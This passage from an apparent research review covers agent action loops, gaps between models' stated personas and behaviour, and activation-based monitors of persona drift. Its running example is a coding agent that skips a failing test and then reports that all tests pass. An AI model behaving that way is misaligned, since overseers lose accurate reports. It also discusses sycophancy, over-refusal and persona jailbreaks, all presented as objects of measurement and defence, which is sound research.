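| Blocking repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
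| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Self-critique when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Ending the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| More random choices (temperature 0.7) | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a loop penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Preference training on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| The same, with added pairs from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

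The blocker refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. It prevented nearly all loops from running, but the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The model still has to write each refused call in full, so the blocker saved no computation. It could also mislead an agent that has good reason to repeat a call, such as a coding agent that fixes a function and reruns the tests, because it would return the old failure. The blocker makes more sense for actions that are expensive or harmful to repeat, such as sending an email.

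Chen and colleagues found that self-critique did little better than a plain reminder. The method comes from Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent writes a critique after a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. Chen and colleagues instead had the model criticise itself partway through a run, whenever a detector found it stuck, so their result is weak evidence about how well the original method works.

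*Feedback That Backfires* also found that telling a model not to repeat itself didn't reduce repetition, but an enforced ban led it to write genuinely different calls. RADAgent's messages, which asked the model to write a summary, ended 12 of 14 loops. Telling a model what to do next may work better than only forbidding its last step, but no study here compares the two directly.

Keeping an explicit record of past actions in the summaries did little to prevent loops. Loop rates were still 52.0% to 62.7%, and the ledger did worse than the standard summary. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has. But their one-line notes worked well, so the agent may struggle to pick out the relevant call from a long list.

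### Training on the agent's own loops

Chen and colleagues' own method, DeLoop, instead changes the model through preference training. This training requires pairs of a better and a worse response to the same input, and DeLoop takes both responses from the agent's own runs.

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, and a program marks every looping action.
2. For each looping action, the program searches the rest of the run for the first action that is neither a loop nor the same call. If there is none, it discards the case.
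3. It pairs the two actions with the history just before the loop. The looping action becomes the rejected response and the later action becomes the preferred one.
4. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one.

In the server-counting run described earlier, the rejected action is the repeated search and the preferred action is the agent's later call to mark the server as visited. Nobody has to supply correct answers or say which runs succeeded.

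The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the history, y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ is the rejected one. π₀ is the probability the original model gives an action, and π is the probability the model in training gives it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

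The preferred and rejected actions both helped reduce looping. Training on the real pairs cut the loop rate to 6.1%. The rate was 37.7% when the model was trained only to imitate the preferred actions, and 41.9% when the rejected actions were kept but each preferred action was replaced with a random one from the same history.

However, the rule doesn't check whether the preferred action was good, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from runs that failed. In the bug fix described earlier, the agent reran the tests three times and then marked the failing test to be skipped. DeLoop would label the reruns as rejected and skipping the test as preferred.

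A test of the trained model suggests that it mainly learned which actions to avoid. Chen and colleagues gave it 250 histories, each ending just before a recorded loop, and had it choose one next action for each. It chose the looping action in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6% before training. It chose the action that eventually ended the loop in the original run in 19.2% of cases, about the same as before, but it submitted a final answer in 24.0%, up from 3.6%. Training also suppressed some useful repetition, as repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8% of all steps.

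The reinforcement-learning penalty had similar effects. It lowers the model's reward for every looping action in new runs and needs no preferred alternative. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* builds preference pairs differently. Its method generates one action from a long history and another from a short history of the same situation, then trains the model to prefer the action that imitates earlier turns less. The paper reports less imitation and better performance across eight environments.

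DeLoop's effect varied outside CodeGym. The version with added pairs from other environments cut the loop rate in ALFWorld, the simulated household, from 55.2% to 27.6%. On a set of web research questions, it lowered the rate from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science environment, 83.5% of runs still looped.

### When loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. Under compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. The same was true of all six models that Chen and colleagues compared. But hard tasks can cause both loops and failure, and failing runs tend to be longer, which gives them more chances to loop.

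Wasted calls seem to explain only part of the association between loops and failure. Chen and colleagues calculated odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure in runs with some feature by the odds in runs without it. With the full history, the ratio was 1.62 for loops but 2.00 for repeated calls that returned something new. Those repeated calls weren't wasted, so their link with failure probably reflects difficult tasks or long runs.

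Removing the loops is a better test of whether they cause failure. The table shows the results after Chen and colleagues trained each model on pairs from its own runs.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after | Success with full history, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
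| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 46.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, loops look mostly like a symptom of failure, because training removed nearly all of them and success barely changed. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both agents solved 30.1% of their runs, but the trained agent averaged 2.7 steps and the untrained agent 13.0. The extra steps added time and expense without producing more correct answers.

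The larger models gained about 7 percentage points, recovering most of what they had lost to compression. This fits the idea that they often had a workable next step but repetition kept them from reaching it. With 300 tasks, each success rate from a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because two models improved by similar amounts.

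Training can change more than looping, though, and less looping did not always go with more success. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the smaller model's pairs, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own pairs, but its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below where it started. Qwen3-8B trained only on pairs from other environments still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs, yet its success rate rose to 31.3%. More random choices raised both looping and success. Most of these figures come from single runs, but together they make it hard to credit every gain to fewer loops.

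An agent can also avoid loops by doing very little. Trained with a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in 0.7% of runs, but it took an average of 1.6 steps and solved 19.3% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues derive a limit for an agent that can't tell repeats from new actions. If each action after compression has a probability of at least δ of being a loop, an agent that averages no more than ε looping actions per task can average at most ε/δ actions after compression. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the limit is two actions per task. A low loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps and the success rate.

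In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) changed an agent's feedback rather than its model. The agent had at most 20 steps to open a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. In a simulation with GPT-4o, they sometimes told the agent the opposite of what its action had done. With accurate feedback, it solved 23.3% of the puzzles. When 40% of the feedback was false, it solved about 2.85 times as many, and action loops were about 26% less common. Across the experiment, the success rate and the probability of loops correlated at −0.69.

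Zenkri and Brock's explanation is that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same state again and makes the same choice, while a false report disrupts the pattern. This is plausible, but their definition of a loop makes the correlation hard to interpret. They count any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial. A trial that succeeds early has less room for such a sequence than one that runs for all 20 steps, so success can reduce loops, just as fewer loops can lead to success. They present loops as a possible mechanism and note that the models they tested are no longer state of the art.

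A loop is most likely to cause failure when the agent has a better option and a limited number of steps to reach it. In the bug fix, the three useless test runs did little harm. The agent failed because it never worked out the right renewal date, and it left the loop by hiding the evidence. A harness that only counted repeated calls would have recorded the end of the loop as a recovery.

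## Testing whether a stated persona matches behaviour

The agent in the bug fix was supposed to be a careful engineer, yet it marked a failing test to be skipped. This is a persona–behaviour gap, a difference between the traits a model claims or has been told to show and what it does when a situation tests them. A harness can find a loop in the record of a single run, but a persona–behaviour gap is harder to find because many runs give the agent no reason to break with its persona. Researchers therefore test for a gap by asking a model to describe its traits, giving it a task in which those traits should affect its choices, and comparing the description with the choices.

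### Comparing stated caution with a card game

Suppose the trait is caution. A questionnaire asks the model to rate statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The task can be the Columbia Card Task, a psychological test of risk-taking that *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted for language models. The model reads a description of 32 face-down cards. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game. The model replies with only the number of cards it chooses to turn over.

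Three imaginary models might give these results:

| Model | Self-rated caution | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 20 |
| B | 4.0 | 8 |
| C | 3.5 | 14 |

If the ratings matched behaviour, models with higher ratings would turn over fewer cards, and the correlation between the two columns would be negative. Here it is +0.5, because the model with the highest self-rating for caution also takes the most risk. A real test would need far more than three models.

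Researchers can't check a single model's rating against its behaviour, because no rule converts a caution rating of 4.5 into a number of cards. They therefore compare several models to see whether a questionnaire could help someone choose the more cautious of two, or they compare one model under several personas to see whether an instruction to be cautious changes what it does.

### Personality questionnaires against behaviour

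Han and colleagues tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They also filled in a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models did three tasks besides the card game.

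- In a test of stereotyping, the model assigned words such as "joy" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answered again after a user had taken the opposite view. The score was how often it switched to the user's answer.
- In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. One score compared its confidence with its accuracy, and another compared the two ratings.

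Research on people suggests how most of these traits should relate to each task. For example, conscientious people tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Only 52% of those went in the direction expected from people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model that clearly beat chance across all its associations, with 82% in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but both results could be due to chance.

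The design makes an association hard to find because it mostly compares each model with itself under slightly different settings. Han and colleagues varied the temperature and used three system prompts: an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". There is little reason to expect these settings to change a model's character, so much of the variation in its questionnaire ratings may be random. Random variation can't predict choices in a card game, so the result is weak evidence about whether ratings could distinguish a cautious model from a reckless one.

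Assigning a persona creates a larger difference to measure. Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, using three versions of the persona, and tested whether the models' self-ratings and behaviour predicted which had received it. On average, a rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the persona by about 52, while the same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by 1.03. The effect on sycophancy was significant for some versions of the persona but not others. A persona with strong self-regulation raised self-rated self-regulation every time but never had a significant effect on the card game.

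The card game is a doubtful test of that persona, however. The prompt tells the model to maximise its total points. Suppose 31 cards earn 10 points each and one card costs 150. After n good cards, the next card is worth on average

(10(31 − n) − 150) / (32 − n)

points. This falls to zero at n = 16, so the best choice is 16 or 17 cards. A model with perfect self-control should make that choice, and so should any other model that can do the arithmetic. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) deals with a related problem by separating how much risk a model perceives from how it acts at a given level of perceived risk. The number of cards alone doesn't separate them. The sycophancy result is better evidence of a gap, although an agreeable person could also stay polite without changing a moral judgement.

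### A questionnaire written for language models

The Big Five describe how people differ, but language models may differ in other ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces a questionnaire based on behaviour that researchers had already observed in models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

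1. Contreras listed 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote 20 statements for each, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half were reversed, so that agreeing with them lowered the score. There were also 60 short scenarios with four possible responses.
2. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, reduced the 240 statements to 100 in five groups. Contreras named these factors responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.
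4. Each model then answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five factors, and three language models rated all of them.

The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. The same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and answers to the statements within each factor were highly consistent. But its scores had almost no relation to how people rated the models' behaviour. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

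| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
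| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People's ratings are noisy, which limits how well any questionnaire could match them. Even a perfect self-report could correlate with the ratings only up to roughly the square root of their reliability, a measure of how consistently they place the models. For guardedness the reliability was 0.62, so the limit is about 0.79. The actual correlation was −0.14, which noise in the ratings can't explain. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded.

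For verbosity, the reliability was only 0.31 and the highest possible correlation about 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 is roughly 70% of the maximum. This is the one factor on which models seem to describe themselves with some accuracy, but the evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). It correlated more strongly with how often a model offered further help (0.35), so the ratings may reflect unrequested extras more than length. When Contreras analysed the 20 requests separately, the correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 requests.

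For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), although both had rated the same behaviour. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. A developer who used only model judges to check an agent's persona would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, so the test needs repeating with more models.

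### Stated values and choices

Other researchers compare what models say they value with what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. Here, a model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to a general question, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions in concrete situations. The two often differ in people as well. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) had already reported substantial differences between models' answers to personality questionnaires and their actions.

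*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models to state their values and then to choose between actions that those values should influence. The stated values predicted the actions poorly, and the size of the gap varied by value, culture and social topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models act on their stated values, using 4,941 scenarios in which models stated values, reasoned about the situation and wrote a dialogue. The dialogue still often failed to match the stated values. Correcting the finished dialogue with a separate auditing system worked better than intervening in the reasoning, which suggests that an outside monitor should check an agent's planned actions as well as its stated reasons.

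Many of these studies measure choices in text, with no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models had to perform the tasks they chose. They had similar preferences, such as explaining concepts and answering well-written questions. Requiring models to perform the tasks measures choice more strictly than a hypothetical scenario does, but a preference for one task over another is weak evidence of whether a model will keep to its principles.

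Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched each statement to its test unusually closely. They reworded questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about the advice a model gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should do so. For each claim, they generated scenarios in which a user asks for advice, with one action that fits the claim and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

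The 25 models rated their agreement with the claims and gave advice in their own words. Another model then classified each piece of advice as favouring one of two actions. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the ratings only with advice on scenarios where people disagreed about what to do. A model that generally recommends considering the other person's view can still advise against it when that person is clearly in the wrong, so including scenarios with an obvious answer would make the model's self-description look less accurate than it is.

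Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results can't be compared directly, because a rating of 3 out of 7 and a rate of 55% have no common scale. The models' rankings are better evidence of a mismatch. Within each trait, the models with higher self-ratings often weren't the ones whose advice showed more of the trait. The models were also told to commit to one action, and might have hedged otherwise.

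### Other explanations for a mismatch

When a model's questionnaire answers don't match its behaviour on a task, the questionnaire may be at fault rather than the model's self-description. There is plenty of evidence that personality questionnaires work badly on models. Contreras reviews several earlier studies of this. In one, three models tended to agree with statements whatever their content, so a model might accept both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". In another, rewording the prompt or reordering the options could nearly reverse a model's measured personality. In a third, models shifted towards socially desirable answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they worked through a questionnaire, with larger shifts in more capable models.

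Contreras's design avoids part of this problem. Each statement appeared in a new conversation, so a model could not adjust its answers to earlier ones, and the reversed statements reduced the effect of indiscriminate agreement. But few reversed statements remained in the final verbosity and boldness scales, and Contreras did not test whether rewording the statements changed the results.

The models' results depended on the form of the question. Contreras ranked the models by their ratings of the statements and again by their choices in the 60 written scenarios, which covered the same kinds of behaviour. The two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Some of the mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour may therefore come from changing the form of the question. The ratings would still be a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do, but that part of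 the mismatch wouldn't show that the model has a false picture of itself.

People's self-descriptions don't predict their behaviour very well either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between broad personality traits and specific acts in people rarely exceed 0.20, so a trait usually accounts for no more than about 4% of the variation. When the link is this weak, many correlations estimated from a modest set of noisy data will have the wrong sign. Models that didn't show the expected pattern in *The Personality Illusion* may therefore have failed a test that a similar sample of people would also have found hard.

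This explanation works less well for Contreras's results. Those ratings covered behaviour over 20 requests, and averaging over many situations should make a real trait easier to see than a single act would. The guardedness result is the hardest to attribute to the method, because the statements described behaviour specific to models, and human and model judges agreed about which models were guarded. Still, 20 chat requests may have given the models too few occasions to be cautious, and a coding agent with permission to delete files would have more.

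### Designs that find agreement

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, looked for conditions under which self-reports do predict behaviour. They replaced questions about broad traits with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of whether people will do something is whether they intend to do it. An item might read, "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

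They gave 11 models these questions and four tasks, first in the same conversation and then in separate ones. In the shared conversation, no Big Five trait correlated above 0.07 with behaviour on the card game, sycophancy or honesty tasks. Answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour much more strongly. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behaviour in the shared conversation matched its behaviour in the separate one.

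| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' answers to questions about themselves no longer matched their behaviour when the questions and the behavioural test were in separate conversations. The answers stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour changed once the questions were no longer in the input, so the questions had apparently influenced it. Asking an agent to describe its persona just before testing it can therefore make the persona look more effective than it is.

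On the implicit bias test, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias can show more of it. But anyone relying on the models' stated intentions would predict the wrong behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.40 for one conversation, which is similar to the figure for people, but this average excludes the implicit bias test. Including it lowers the average to 0.25.

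The best evidence that stated persona and behaviour still agree in separate conversations comes from honesty. But the honesty task scores how a model rates its confidence in factual answers, so it compares two sets of ratings and tests no other action. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, at about 0.65 each. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 when the conversations were separated, although the largest Qwen model had done best in *The Personality Illusion*.

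Personas again changed the models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 different characters, its self-reports usually became more consistent from one conversation to another. But no model that had lost the link between self-report and behaviour regained it, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Contreras reviews an earlier study of 18 models in which assigned personas did change the models' later writing in the expected ways. A model can probably adopt a character's style more easily than it can make that character's decisions.

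The answers a model is allowed to give also affect how consistent it looks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their choices in concrete scenarios. When models could answer "neutral" about their preferences but had to choose in the scenarios, agreement rose markedly, because the neutral answers filtered out preferences too weak to influence a choice. When models could answer "neutral" in both, they often declined to choose in the scenarios, and for many models the correlation between preferences and choices fell to around zero or below.

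These findings suggest asking the coding agent a narrow question rather than whether it is careful in general. A developer could ask the model in one conversation whether it would ever skip a failing test to finish a task. In separate runs, the developer could then give it many bugs for which skipping a test is an easy way to finish, both with and without the instruction to be a careful engineer. An answer of "never" can be compared directly with a count of skipped tests, whereas a caution rating can't be compared directly with a number of cards. The test needs many runs, because if the agent skips a test in 2% of them, a trial of 20 runs has about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong.

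## Detecting persona drift during a long run

Persona drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned or usual persona during a long conversation or run. A separate test can miss it, because an agent that usually keeps to its persona at the start of a task may behave differently after hours of work. To catch drift in time, a program has to check repeatedly while the agent works, either by comparing the agent's replies with a fixed reference or by measuring the activations that produced them.

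### Checking the text

Researchers sometimes have language models play people, such as patients in therapy. These simulated people often drift from their personas, as when a patient with depression becomes cheerful after a few kind words. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces three measures of this drift, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge.

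- Prompt-to-line consistency compares each reply with the persona description. The judge sees one reply at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The score is the share of replies that fit the description.
- Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with the speaker's earlier ones. The judge sees the conversation but not the description. A reply fails if it clearly conflicts with even one earlier reply, and the score is the share of replies after the first that pass.
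- Q&A consistency uses repeated probe questions. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the description, and the model answers them again at each point in the conversation. The score is the share of correct answers.

One of the paper's dialogues shows how these measures can disagree. The model plays Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In the first reply, Ethan says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. In the second he recalls rescuing a hiker from a cliff, and in the other three he talks about his organisation's work with local communities. The judge marked the first two replies as contradicting the description and the other three as fitting it, so prompt-to-line consistency is 3/5 = 0.6. But no reply clearly contradicts an earlier one, so line-to-line consistency should be 4/4 = 1. The last three replies continue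 the invented story and pass the prompt-to-line check only because the judge evaluates each reply separately.

Line-to-line consistency can also fall while prompt-to-line consistency stays high. Suppose the agent fixing the bug writes that the contract renews on 28 February, then that a test has failed, then that the contract should renew on 1 March. All three messages suit a careful engineer, so prompt-to-line consistency is 1. The third conflicts with the first, so line-to-line consistency is 1/2, although the agent was right to correct itself.

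The table gives the average scores for Llama-8B.

| Role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in open conversation | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |

In open conversation the model hardly ever contradicted itself, but it often contradicted its persona description, as in Ethan's case. Its Q&A scores were higher than its prompt-to-line scores in every role. One likely reason is that the model sees the description again when it answers the questions, so it can look up the answers even if it strayed from the persona in conversation.

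The judge seems about as reliable as a person. Abdulhai and colleagues put its agreement with people at 76.7% in their text and 80.0% in a table. The corresponding figures for agreement between people are lower, at 69.2% and 72.9%.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding each reply that the judge rated as consistent with the description. Compared with the untrained model, prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. The paper's summary reports a drop in inconsistency of over 55%, which matches only the open-conversation figure. The same measure was used for the training reward and the final score, so the model may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. People also rated the trained model as more consistent, but they checked only ten dialogues.

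For a coding agent, a judge also needs to read the agent's actions, because the persona shows in them as well as in its words. In the bug fix, the closing message that all tests pass fits the persona of a careful engineer. A judge could detect the break with that persona only if it also read the command that marked the test to be skipped.

### Early evidence and attention decay

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift without a judge model. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, such as an order always to reply in French. Once the conversation was over and test questions could no longer influence it, a program went back to each round, replaced the last message with a test question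 and collected a new answer. Simple code scored each answer, for instance by detecting its language.

In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow the other copy's, although it had seen only the replies those instructions produced.

Li and colleagues suggest that attention decay causes the drift. When a model writes a token, it divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share going to the system prompt stayed nearly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone doesn't explain this pattern, because if the model spread its attention evenly, the share would fall smoothly. A 100-token prompt would get 20% of the attention when the conversation reached 500 tokens and 5% at 2,000. The measurements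 show only that drift and attention decay occur together, and Li and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis. They also propose a way to increase attention to the system prompt, and report that it balances stability and performance better than two alternatives.

Later research also found drift among interacting models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work in which instructions to debate made the personas of several such models less stable. But newer models don't necessarily drift further with each turn. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's character depended mostly on the latest user message. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' replies changed early in coding sessions and changed little after that. These papers studied a model's default character rather than how well it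 follows an explicit instruction, such as replying in French, so they don't show that newer models have overcome the problem Li and colleagues measured.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as empathy. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes how to build one, using a small Llama model.

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other calls for its opposite.
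2. The model under study answers a set of questions under every prompt, and a program saves its activations for the 400 responses.
3. Another model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each response shows the trait. The program keeps responses to the first kind of prompt that score above 50 and responses to the opposite kind that score below 50.
4. The program averages the activations over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each group. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

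*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses nearly the same method for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, taking activations from layer 20 of the model's 28.

To check a new reply, a program averages its activations into a list of numbers h and projects it onto the persona vector v:

score = (h · v) / |v|

Suppose a model had only two activations. If they average (3, 5) in careful responses and (0, 1) in careless ones, the vector for carefulness is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A reply with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. A later reply with activations (1, 0.5) scores only 1, so the program could raise an alarm. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same and takes almost no time.

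The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors. According to Lu and colleagues, the 2025 paper that introduced the vectors showed that they can detect changes in a model's character caused by further training. This result compares two versions of a model, so it doesn't establish how well the vectors detect drift within a run. Each vector also covers only the trait it was built for.

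### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues extended the idea from single traits to chatbots' default helpful character. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles and asked the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the activations from the responses that expressed it. The assistant axis is the average activation for the model's default replies minus the average for the roles it fully played. Reviewers and consultants lie towards the assistant end of the axis, and ghosts and bards towards the other.

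Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations with distressed users and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models therefore seem to react mainly to what the user has just written. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal trading tips. It moved back towards the assistant end as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

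A model's position on the axis partly predicts harmful replies. When Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next, the position after the first message correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52. Position is a rough guide, because the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant but the demon role produces more harmful answers.

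The same axis can be used to limit drift through activation capping, which changes the activations whenever the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 2, the formula raises a projection of 1 to 2 and leaves a projection of 3 unchanged.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a persona to get around a model's safety training. Overall scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed a conversation in which Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

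Persona vectors and the assistant axis, like probes, are outside monitors that need access to the model's activations. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length, and their users were simulated.

### Telling drift from a requested change

A change of character is sometimes legitimate. A user may ask a coding agent to explain a bug in the voice of a pirate, and a simulated patient may have good reason to feel better after several sessions. A score from any of the measures is not enough on its own to determine whether a change was legitimate.

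| Measure | What it compares the agent with | What happens if the user requests a new role |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | Persona description | The role counts as drift unless someone adds it to the description |
| Line-to-line | Earlier replies | Replies fail if they contradict what the agent wrote before the change |
| Q&A | Answers taken from the description | Answers given in the new role count as wrong |
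| Li and colleagues' test questions | Original instruction | A switch from French to English counts as drift, even on request |
| Persona vector | One chosen trait | The score changes if the role changes that trait |
| Assistant axis | Default character | The score can fall even if the role is harmless |

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalise justified changes. *Many Are My Names* (2026) treats a similar direction, from assistant to roleplay, only as a measuring scale, not as the model's one true persona direction. It is sensible to read all these scores this way, as evidence that the agent has moved, and to check the user's messages for whether anyone asked it to.

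A monitor could update the persona description after each legitimate request to change it, while keeping a short list of commitments that apply in every role. A coding agent asked to write like a pirate could then do so without raising an alarm, but skipping a failing test would still raise one.

### Tests on coding agents

Few tests of persona drift involve agents that use tools. The largest is by Ding and colleagues, who collected 57 real sessions from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their main comparison used one Claude Code session of 9,643 agent steps and 23 models from ten organisations.

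At 12 points in the session, a program gave each model an excerpt of the session so far and told it to set the coding aside and answer an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. The program kept the answer out of the session so that the question could not affect the rest of the run. As a control, it asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3, giving 3 to a typical assistant's answer, such as one that denies having preferences, and 0 to one that simply picks Python. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the session excerpt.

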